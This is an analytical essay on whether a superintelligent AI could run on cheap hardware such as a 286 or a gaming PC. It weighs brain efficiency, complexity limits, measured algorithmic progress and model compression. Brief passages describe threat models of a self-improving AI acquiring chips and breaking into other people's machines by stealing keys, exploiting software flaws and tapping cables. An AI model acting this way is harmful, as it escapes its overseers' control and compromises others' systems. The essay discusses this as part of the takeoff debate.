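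Future hardware gains won't improve a card that is already in somebody's PC. A future card that draws the same power but is 200 times as efficient could perform about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second with 32-bit numbers. That is 20 times Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain and a fifth of the highest estimates. Energy alone doesn't prevent human-level thinking at home, since a brain does it on about 20 watts and the RTX 5090 draws nearly 30 times as much. Electricity isn't the main expense in a data centre either. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of power for an H100 would cost about $3,000, when the chip sold for $30,000.

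### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy to compute than thermodynamics requires, because neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can carry another pulse. Cannell thinks this claim is badly wrong, and that the brain's energy efficiency affects how fast a takeoff could be.

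He set out his reasons in *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could still improve a million-fold after AI matches the brain. That might take two decades at the usual pace, but an AI that designed chips might do it much faster. If the brain is instead close to the limit, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains just to match it, leaving little room for a sudden leap.

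Cannell argues that a bit using only kT ln 2 of energy is wrong half the time, and that a reliable bit needs about 50 times as much. He treats a wire as a row of elements about a nanometre long, each of which must use this larger amount to pass a bit along, which comes to about 1 watt for all the brain's wiring. He thinks a synapse does something like an 8-bit multiplication, which takes about 100,000 charged particles, and that all the synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so it would be within a factor of ten or so of the limit for an organ of its size.

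*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* calculates what Yudkowsky's claim of a million-fold improvement on the brain's energy efficiency would require. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts uses 10⁻¹³ joules for each. A machine a million times more efficient would have 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a whole multiplication, only about 35 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a single bit.

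Graphics cards are much less energy-efficient than brains on Cannell's figures, because their memory is separate from their processors. He calculates that moving 10¹⁵ bits of connection data across the 3 centimetres between them takes 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the program must store as much as the brain's synapses do. With Byrnes's upper limit of 100 gigabytes, the same formula gives 240 watts, which a gaming PC can supply.

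### The dispute over the physics

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil, argues that a machine can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit. It needs to lose only kT ln 2 when it erases one, however reliable the bit is. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy; a hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer also need not multiply with charged particles as a synapse does, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure for a synapse.

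Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the stored energy every time they switch. He agreed that he should always specify this. He still denied that any machine could reach kT ln 2 at a useful speed and reliability.

Cannell's treatment of wires drew further criticism in a prize contest that he had partly funded. Byrnes, one of the four winners, pointed out that the voltage on a short wire in a chip rises along the whole length at once. The wire therefore holds a single bit and does not copy it from one nanometre to the next, so there is no reason to count a separate energy loss for each nanometre. Another comment calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable at 5 gigahertz could carry about 160 gigabits a second while losing 0.9 watts as heat. Per bit and millimetre, that is less than a hundredth of the loss Cannell had given as the lowest possible. The organiser,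 who calls his judgement a layman's and had once given a talk on Cannell's views, concludes in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the wire model is "likely invalid".

However, a stiff cable does not fit on a chip, and for engineering reasons the wires on real chips do use about as much energy as Cannell said. His mistake matters most for predictions about unfamiliar machines in the distant future. His estimate for present graphics cards is close to the mainstream. He puts them within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limit, and Ho and colleagues put the H100 within a factor of about 200.

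### What this means for a sudden leap

A commenter on DaemonicSigil's essay objected that Yudkowsky never expected an AI to improve the thermodynamics of its chips by rewriting its code. This objection is decisive for the question of cheap hardware, because the claims about the 286 and the gaming PC concern how many operations a mind needs, and an argument about the energy used per operation cannot refute them.

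Cannell replied that in the first days or weeks, before any new chips arrive, a leap of many factors of ten could come only from software, and he expects little gain there. Evolution has experimented with neural circuits for half a billion years and arrived at similar designs in distant lineages, and researchers have now found the same designs again. He compares this with video games, where programmers reached the limits of each new machine within a few years. He says even clever programmers will not get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s.

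He admits that this part of his case, which matters most here, is "softer and less quantitative". A game engine has to draw particular pictures, which determines much of its computation in advance. Nobody has specified what a mind must compute to do science, so nobody can say that present programs are close to the minimum. Evolution also searched only among circuits that living cells can build and that helped animals reproduce.

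His stronger argument is that if an AI has to train each improved version from scratch, the world's supply of chips limits how fast it can improve. In 2023 Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end graphics chips, with a combined capacity of about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He put the training of a human-level AI at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and assumed that each further step takes ten times as much. At the high end, all those chips together would not finish one step in a week, while at the low end they might finish three. An AI would also have to obtain the chips, and he estimated that only about a tenth were available to rent. Chips have become faster and more numerous since then, so the limit is looser now. It disappears if an AI can improve without retraining, or if a better method trains a mind with far less computation.

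Other critics said, correctly, that the brain's efficiency hardly matters, because an AI can simply use more power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an AI on a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would use about $2 of electricity an hour, which is less than most workers earn. Cannell accepts that machines will surpass people, though he disputes how quickly. But an AI that makes up for inefficiency with more chips and power needs the large installations that cheap hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

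### Tasks with a proven minimum

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no program, however clever its author, will do a task in fewer than a certain number of steps. Sorting is the standard example. Suppose a program has to put n items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. There are n! possible orders, where n! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The program therefore needs enough comparisons to make 2ᵏ at least as large as n!:

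k ≥ log₂(n!), which is roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n

Sorting ten items takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because they have 3,628,800 possible orders. Sorting a million items takes at least about 18.5 million. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never takes more than 19 million for a million items, so a superintelligence could reduce the worst case by less than 3%.

That proof applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can sort them without comparisons by going through the list once, counting how many times each mark occurs, and writing the marks out in order. The work then grows in proportion to n. Designers can often avoid a proven limit by changing the method or the question.

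### Hard problems

Mathematicians have no such proof for many tasks that look far harder. One example is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within a given distance. Checking a proposed route is quick because it only requires adding up the route's length, but 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but the worst-case time of every known exact method still grows very rapidly with the number of cities.

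This problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, because a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Most experts believe no quick method exists, but nobody has proved it.

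Several writers have argued that such problems will keep any AI from getting far ahead of people. The technology writer Ramez Naam suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind may rise with the square of the intelligence wanted, or even exponentially. Suppose it rises with the square, and a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2. One way to work this out is that the AI, with twice the team's ability, can build a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, at 2.8. The next one reaches 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. If difficulty rose in proportion to intelligence, the series would go 2, 4, 8 and never level off. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, similarly argued that some mathematics will always be too hard for computers, so people who work on it need not fear for their jobs.

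The essayist Gwern Branwen answered both in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Hardness results apply to methods that must be exact, fully general and fast even in the worst case, and practical work rarely needs all three. Finding the shortest route through many cities is formally hard, but by 2007 programs had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest. Other programs have found the exact shortest route for as many as 85,900. *10 quick takes about AGI* rejects the argument for the same reason. Go is also formally very hard, and programs now play it far better than any person, though they haven't solved it.

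Gwern adds that people face the same hard problems. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put it, robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not quick solutions to NP problems. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two programs can belong to the same class even if one is always a thousand times faster.

A small advantage can also grow when it applies repeatedly. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, with a leading chess program of 2016. Based on their ratings, the program should score about 94% against him in single games and win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, in Naam's own series, a mind that levels off at four times the ability of the whole team that built it has still left people far behind.

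Gwern's remaining answer is that an AI can buy or take more computers. This rebuts Naam, who assumed a fixed amount of computing power, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI could do everything on one gaming PC. Gwern himself doubts that an AI unable to get out of a single computer could be very intelligent. Only his other answers apply to a small machine. They are good, but each has to work for the particular task, and approximation doesn't work for every task.

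Both kinds of limit apply to codebreaking. As far as anybody knows, the only way to break a well-designed cipher with a 256-bit key is to try the possible keys, and there are about 10⁷⁷ of them. Even if trying each key erased only one bit, at Landauer's minimum energy, the search would use more than a trillion times the energy that the sun will give off in its lifetime. No superintelligence could do that with any number of ordinary chips. But intelligence agencies seldom attack a good cipher directly. According to Gwern, they instead steal keys, find mistakes in the software, tamper with computers in the post and tap the cables where the data travels unencrypted. An AI trying to get into other people's machines could use much the same methods, few of which need much computing power.

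### The smallest possible mind

No known theorem gives a useful minimum size for a generally intelligent program. Proving one would require an exact definition of the task, like the one we have for sorting, and there is no agreed definition of general intelligence. Such proofs are rare even for exactly defined problems. For example, mathematicians cannot yet rule out a short, fast program for the travelling salesman problem.

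Mathematics sets a minimum size for stored facts. There are only 2ᵏ different strings of k bits, so a memory of k bits cannot distinguish more than 2ᵏ possibilities. A program that had to memorize a list of a million random ten-digit telephone numbers would therefore take up at least about 4.2 megabytes, even with the best compression. But scientific work does not require memorizing such lists. Most useful knowledge is far from random, so it can be compressed, though nobody knows how far. A program with a disk or a network connection can also look facts up.

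Only finitely many programs fit in a 286 or a gaming PC, so each machine has a limit on its ability. Nobody knows whether either limit is above the human level.

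## How far have better algorithms replaced hardware?

Theory gives no useful minimum size for a capable program, so the best evidence comes from programs that people have already improved. If a new program does the same job as an old one on a machine a thousand times slower, better algorithms have replaced a thousandfold increase in hardware speed. In a few fields, researchers can test this directly by running new software at the speed of old computers and old software on new ones.

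### Chess

Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. In 2020 a pseudonymous experimenter estimated how much hardware a modern program would have needed. Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, played thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. The experimenter used the results to rate it at each speed, then matched the speeds to old processors. Stockfish 8 still played at Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. A desktop computer with the right program could therefore have matched him three years before Deep Blue did.

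This fits Christiano's remark that superhuman chess takes less computation than an insect's brain performs. A honeybee has about a billion synapses. Even using Carlsmith's lowest figures, its brain performs 10⁸ operations a second, more than the 486's roughly 7 × 10⁷.

The experimenter did not install the program on a real 486, and let it use a gigabyte of memory, far more than a home computer had in 1994, though memory seems to matter little in chess. More importantly, the modern program lost its advantage on very slow machines. Halving the speed lowered its rating by only 32 points at the top of the speed range, but by about 300 at the bottom. At 4.3 million instructions a second, roughly four times the speed of a 286, its rating was 1,910, which is good for a club player but far below champion level.

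The same experimenter then tested old programs on new machines in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, while good desktop processors became eight times faster over the same period. Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, had to examine 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 13 to match it. When both ran at full speed on a modern machine, Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games and drew the other 18.

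An 800-fold improvement over about 25 years is only 1.3-fold a year. But hippke credits software with about 77% of the rating points that chess programs gained over that period, compared with about half over the eight years between the two Stockfish versions. Software's share is larger over longer periods because each further doubling of speed adds fewer points. Claims that software accounts for "half of progress" therefore mean little unless they specify the period and the measure.

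### Logic problems

In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, a program must decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. SAT is NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem, but modern programs solve many large practical examples. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new programs on a PC from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved, from the worst program in each group to the best.

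| | Programs of 1996–2003 | Programs of 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer of 1999 | 37 to 73 | 77 to 106 |
| Computer of 2019 | 71 to 93 | 188 to 195 |

New software on the old computer solved slightly more problems than old software on the new one, so two decades of better algorithms were worth at least as much as two decades of better hardware. But combining them gained much more than the sum of their separate gains. The best result with old software on the old computer was 73 problems solved. The new computer alone added 20, the new software alone added 33, and both together added 122, so the new software needed a fast machine for most of its gains.

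Fichte and colleagues caution that other problems or programs might give a different result. They also chose problems that the old programs had some chance of solving.

### How unevenly algorithms improve

Chess and SAT are popular research topics, so their algorithms may have improved more than most. An earlier survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), found gains from algorithms that were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. The essay *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* calls this similarity a coincidence that needs explaining, because hardware comes from huge companies, while algorithms seem to come from a very different process. One possible explanation is that faster computers let researchers test more ideas and work on larger problems. If so, algorithms would improve more slowly once hardware stopped improving.

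Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied a much wider sample of 113 problems that textbooks treat as important, such as sorting a list. They traced the best exact method for each through more than 1,100 research papers. About half of the problems had seen little or no improvement, but 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the old method's work grew exponentially with the size of the problem and someone found a method whose work grew far more slowly.

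The gains depended heavily on the size of the problem. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes n log₂ n. With a thousand items the new method is about 100 times faster, and with a million items it is about 50,000 times faster. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms had improved faster than hardware for only 18% of problems with a thousand items, but for 43% of problems with a billion. In an extreme case, theorists have known since 1990 of methods for multiplying matrices that are faster in principle, but their fixed overhead is so large that apparently nobody has ever used them.

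Progress also came in rare, large jumps. During the 1970s, researchers improved the methods for 34% of the problems then known. The rate fell in later decades, perhaps because some methods, such as those for sorting by comparison, had already reached a proven minimum.

It is hard to say which of these groups general intelligence resembles. The survey covers only exact methods with guaranteed answers, and thinking is seldom exact or guaranteed to be right. The survey does show that rapid progress on some problems does not guarantee progress on another.

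### Training neural networks

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in neural networks by how much computation it takes to train a network to a fixed level of performance. The 44-fold gain that Ngo cited to Yudkowsky is an estimate from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The paper used as its target the image-recognition score of AlexNet, a 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom. By 2019, training a network to that score took 44 times less computation, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

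Hernandez and Brown warned that the figure of 44 may greatly understate progress, because they could start counting only when a network first reached the target score. Reaching it with the methods of ten years earlier might have taken an astronomical amount of computation, so the figure leaves out the inventions that made the ability possible. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the largest gains come from new kinds of algorithm, although nobody can put a useful number on those gains.

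*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the standard estimate for language models. The three researchers who estimated the limits of chips also worked on this paper. It fits a statistical model to hundreds of published language models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Over roughly a decade, that compounded to a gain of about 22,000-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study.

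Later estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models, measured across a range of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of threefold to 60-fold.

The 60-fold figure comes from a quick analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. Its author warned that it might contain major mistakes. Using estimates of each model's training computation, the analysis tracked the smallest training run that had so far reached each average score on ten benchmarks. The computation needed fell almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average across score levels, and 16-fold at the median level. Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable.

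This analysis measures how quickly developers match an ability once somebody has demonstrated it. They can do so quickly because they know the ability is possible and can train small models on the output of large ones. Newer models also tend to be trained on more material like the benchmarks. Many of them reason at length before answering, which saves computation in training but requires more for each answer. Studies that measure only how well a network predicts text leave out most of these effects.

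The author and the critic disagreed less about what would happen next. The critic forecast that the training computation needed to match one particular 2025 model would fall about 13-fold in a year, and the author thought this quite likely. The critic still expected true catch-up progress to be slower, because benchmark scores exaggerate it. Catch-up progress benefits a household computer no matter who paid for the large models that made it possible. But fast catch-up is poor evidence that someone with only small machines could have found the same program alone.

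### The cost of running a model

A gaming PC only has to run the program, which somebody else may have trained on other hardware. The cost of running AI has fallen very quickly by some measures. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 280-fold fall between late 2022 and late 2024 in the cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The paper rightly warns against comparing this fall in price with the 44-fold gain in image recognition, which was measured in operations.

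The price of using AI models falls because chips get cheaper, competition squeezes profits, and programs get more efficient. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They collected prices from April 2024 onwards and calculated the cost of running each model through an entire benchmark, which accounts for models that are cheap per token but use many more tokens. Among models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

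They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a remaining price drop of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The estimate depends on how well competition works and covers less than two years.

The average combines very different rates for different levels of ability. On a test of graduate-level science, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This may be because developers find the easy savings soon after an ability first appears and have less left to find later. If so, extending the 31-fold rate for a decade would greatly overestimate how far prices will fall.

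A model can become cheaper to run without getting smaller. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the savings among the top models may come from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the computer still has to store all the parameters, so the price can fall a long way while the model remains too large for a gaming card.

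*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine the evidence. It pools the inference estimate from *The Price of Progress*, which it puts at 3.2-fold a year, with three estimates based on training. The combined estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli uses this rate in a model of self-improving AI and finds it the most uncertain of the inputs that matter to the outcome.

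| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training computation for a fixed image-recognition score, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training computation for equally good text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | Computation for fixed performance across benchmarks | about 6-fold |
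| Catch-up analysis of 2023–2025 models | Smallest training run for a fixed benchmark average | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a model at a fixed score, hardware gains removed | about 3-fold |
| Tadepalli | Pool of one inference and three training estimates | 2.5-fold |

### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

All these rates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements, including the move to the modern design, cut the computation needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their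 separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

Adding published estimates for improvements the study had not tested, such as better training text and mixtures of experts, brought the total gain for small models to about 76-fold. The standard estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold.

Their explanation is that the most important improvements help large training runs more. Until 2017 many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token after another. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, then replaced them. For both designs, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of the training computation C:

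error = a × C⁻ᵇ

The exponent b is larger for transformers than for LSTMs. If b₁ is the LSTM's exponent and b₂ the transformer's, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(b₂/b₁) to match a transformer trained with computation C. The transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of these two amounts, therefore grows as C^(b₂/b₁ − 1). If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

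In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives an advantage of 352-fold. Developers also learned to balance model size better against the amount of training text, which contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale. The improvements that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, within a factor of seven of the standard estimate.

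*Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested this possibility by letting the exponents change over time. The estimated changes were close to zero, so the paper left them out. But its data came from published models, and later models were generally also larger, which makes it hard to tell whether an improvement came from better methods or from methods that work better at scale. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that the exponents differ is stronger because a controlled experiment avoids this problem.

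Their figure for large models is much less certain. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and they extended the trend over roughly a millionfold increase in computation, so a small error in either exponent would change the result considerably. They also covered methods only up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason. The finding that matters for cheap hardware, that progress at small scale was slow, does not depend on this extrapolation.

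*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that better algorithms have helped less at small scale than at large scale, but suggests this is partly because of what researchers were looking for. Computing budgets were growing fast, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work well on bigger machines. If they had expected to keep the same small computers, they might have found different methods.

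### What this means for small machines

"Small scale" in these experiments means very little computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware. At full speed, an RTX 5090 graphics card performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 48 seconds, but it would need about two years to perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale at which the estimated gain exceeds 3,000-fold. Someone who trains a model on a gaming PC for months would therefore benefit from much of the progress, though still less than a company with a data centre.

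The owner can also download a model that a company trained at far larger scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that most of the gains in developers' best models came from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in computing power over the period studied. Better methods, both shared and company-specific, mattered much more for the smallest models that reach a given score. This is compatible with slow progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP, because even the small models that companies publish are usually far larger than the networks in those experiments.

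The outlook is worse for Yudkowsky's older machines. At 4 bits each, about 32 million parameters would fill a 286's 16 megabytes, so the transformers in Gundlach's experiments are about the largest it could hold. A decade of intense research cut the computation needed to train networks of this size to a given level by a factor of less than 100. The experiments did not test how capable a 32-million-parameter network could become with much longer training or a large model as teacher, and Yudkowsky's program might not be a neural network. But none of this evidence suggests that a 286 could run a human-level mind.

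### Can the trend continue for many more factors of ten?

The highest estimates of the brain's computing power imply that human-level thinking takes as much arithmetic as about 1,000 gaming cards can do, so running it on one card would require algorithms about 1,000 times more efficient. Chess programs became nearly 1,000 times more efficient over 25 years, and language models became 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient in about a decade at the scale of large training runs. It is reasonable to expect that people could reduce the arithmetic of a first human-level AI by a similar amount, though nobody has shown that memory needs would fall as far.

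Yudkowsky's 286 would need a much larger improvement in algorithms. Even Byrnes's upper estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations a second, is about 100 million times the 286's speed. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, it would close that gap in about 17 years. But that calculation applies a rate measured mostly on large neural networks to a machine that could hold only a tiny one. It also assumes that the rate would last through a 100-million-fold improvement, when the record covers only about a 10,000-fold one.

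The choice of comparison can also make a trend look endless. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but keeps a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. The gain over LSTMs keeps rising because the models grow, even if nobody invents anything new, so this kind of progress stops on a machine of fixed size.

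Yudkowsky's argument did not rely on a trend, so none of this refutes it. The record includes one switch to a new kind of algorithm, from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach's team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. But that switch helped most where computing power was plentiful, and a program for a 1995 home computer would need a discovery that helps most where it is scarce. If *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is right about researchers' incentives, few of them have looked for one.

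## How small can a capable model be made?

Few researchers look for new kinds of program that suit small machines, but many work on shrinking existing models. In October 2026 the French company Mistral announced Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Mistral lists it as open-weight, and Exame reported that the company planned to publish the parameters on 27 October.

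At 16 bits each, these parameters take up 2,100 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up 525 gigabytes, which would require 17 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. The cards alone would cost about $112,000 at late-2026 prices and draw nearly 10 kilowatts at full load. To run on one card, the model would have to shrink by about another factor of 16, or most of it would have to be stored outside the card's memory.

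### Using only some of the parameters

Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to groups called experts. At each layer, a small part of the network called the router scores the experts for the current token and picks a few of them, and the computer skips the rest. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token, under 5% of its total.

At 4 bits, the computer therefore reads about 25 gigabytes per token instead of 525. If each of the 17 cards holds a few layers of the network and the cards take turns, only one card reads at a time, at 1,790 gigabytes a second. That allows at most 73 tokens a second in one conversation. A network of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would be limited to about three.

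The computer must still store every expert, because the router may pick any of them for the next token. A PC with one card could keep the experts on a solid-state drive and load them as needed. Fast drives for home computers read roughly 7 to 14 gigabytes a second, which gives these times:

| Where the parameters are | Reading speed | Time per token | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of 17 gaming cards | 1,790 GB/s | 0.014 seconds | about 2 minutes |
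| Very fast solid-state drive | 14 GB/s | 1.8 seconds | about 5 hours |
| Fast solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 3.5 seconds | about 10 hours |

An ordinary gaming PC could run a trillion-parameter model, but it would produce only 9 to 18 million tokens in a year of continuous work. A model that reasons before it answers could plausibly use 10,000 tokens on one hard problem, so the PC could work through about 900 to 1,800 such problems a year. The software can improve on this somewhat by keeping the most-used parts of the network on the graphics card.

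Byrnes hoped that most of a mind's knowledge would be unused at any moment, so that a PC could keep it in slower memory. Mixture-of-experts models partly support this, since 95% of Large 4 is unused for any one token. But the router selects experts again for every token at every layer, so it is hard to load the right ones in advance.

Running many conversations at once also helps less than with an ordinary network, because different tokens need different experts. If the router picked experts at random, a hundred conversations would together use about 99% of the parameters at each step. The fastest drive in the table would take 38 seconds to read them all, so the PC would produce fewer than three tokens a second across all the conversations.

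### Storing each parameter in fewer bits

Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values. Four bits allow 16 values, and a block of neighbouring parameters usually shares a scale that sets how far apart the values are. The scales also take up space, so a real 4-bit file of Large 4 would be somewhat larger than 525 gigabytes. Halving the bits per parameter also nearly doubles the speed of a single conversation, because the computer has half as much data to read.

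Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured what the rounding costs. They trained 465 language models of 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, some at full precision and some with rounding throughout. When they rounded a finished model, its error in predicting text rose by approximately:

extra error = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/g)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and P is the number of bits left per parameter. C, a, b and g are constants that Kumar and colleagues fitted to their results. Each bit removed multiplies the extra error by the same factor, so going from 4 bits to 3 does far more damage than going from 8 to 7. Because a and b are similar, the extra error for a given P depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on more text stores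 more information in each parameter, so small changes to the parameters do more harm. Beyond some amount of text, further training makes the rounded model worse.

The models that fit on a household machine's single card are often those that rounding harms most, because developers train small models on far more text per parameter to make up for their size. Under a common rule, about 20 tokens per parameter is the best use of a fixed training budget. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, had about 2,000. A trillion-parameter model trained on the same text should tolerate rounding better.

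Developers can reduce the harm by rounding during training, so that the parameters adapt to it. Kumar and colleagues found that a network trained this way behaves like a somewhat smaller network at full precision. Rounding can still be worthwhile, because a network with twice as many parameters at 8 bits takes up the same memory as the original at 16 bits and predicts text better. Kumar and colleagues estimated that the best precision for training is 7 or 8 bits. Training below 4 bits would require a network more than four times as large, which would use up most or all of the memory saved.

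They checked these rules only on models of one design with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and did not test how well the rounded models performed tasks. They also note that design changes can recover much of what very low precision loses. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that their formula for training fits poorly at low precision when the numbers are in floating-point form, the kind AI chips mostly use. Its own formula still includes a point beyond which training on more text harms a low-precision model. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a separate study by Ouyang and colleagues, which similarly found that large or lightly trained models withstand rounding well, while fully trained ones lose a lot. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but several groups have found that heavily trained models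 are harder to compress.

### Removing parameters

Pruning deletes the parameters that contribute least, either one by one or in whole blocks. Deleting single parameters saves less memory than the number deleted suggests, because the file must record which ones are missing. If half of the parameters in a 4-bit model are deleted, marking each position as deleted or kept takes one bit, and the kept parameters take an average of two bits per position. The model then needs 3 bits per original parameter instead of 4, which saves a quarter of the memory rather than half. Deleting whole blocks avoids this overhead, but every block probably contains some parameters that matter.

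*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai et al., 2024) compares models of different sizes by their density, which is a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a standard reference model would need to score equally well on a set of benchmarks. The paper found that pruned and distilled models usually have a lower density than the originals, so cutting a model in half tends to remove more than half of its effective size. Someone who wants a model for a gaming card may therefore do better with one designed and trained at that size than with a larger model cut down to fit.

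### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary training, a network learns from the token that came next in the text. In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%, the student learns that both were reasonable, whereas the text shows only the word that was used. The student can therefore learn more from each token.

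In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teacher models, and student models to imitate them, with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and on up to 512 billion tokens. How well a student performed depended on how well its teacher predicted text, whatever the teacher's size. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student, because its predictions became too hard for the student to imitate. A developer therefore cannot keep improving a small model just by choosing stronger teachers.

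Given enough text, small models trained in the ordinary way did as well as distilled ones or better. Distillation reduces the computation needed to approach the best performance a network of a given size can reach, but it doesn't raise that limit. Busbridge and colleagues measured only how well the small models predicted English web text. Developers also train small models on solutions that large models have written out, which takes much less computation, but the study did not test this method.

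The large model has to exist first. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 data-centre chips, according to Exame. The full cost of making a small model this way has three parts. In a simplified version of the formula that Busbridge and colleagues use, it is:

FLOP = 6 × Nₛ × Dₛ + 2 × Nₜ × Dₛ + 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ

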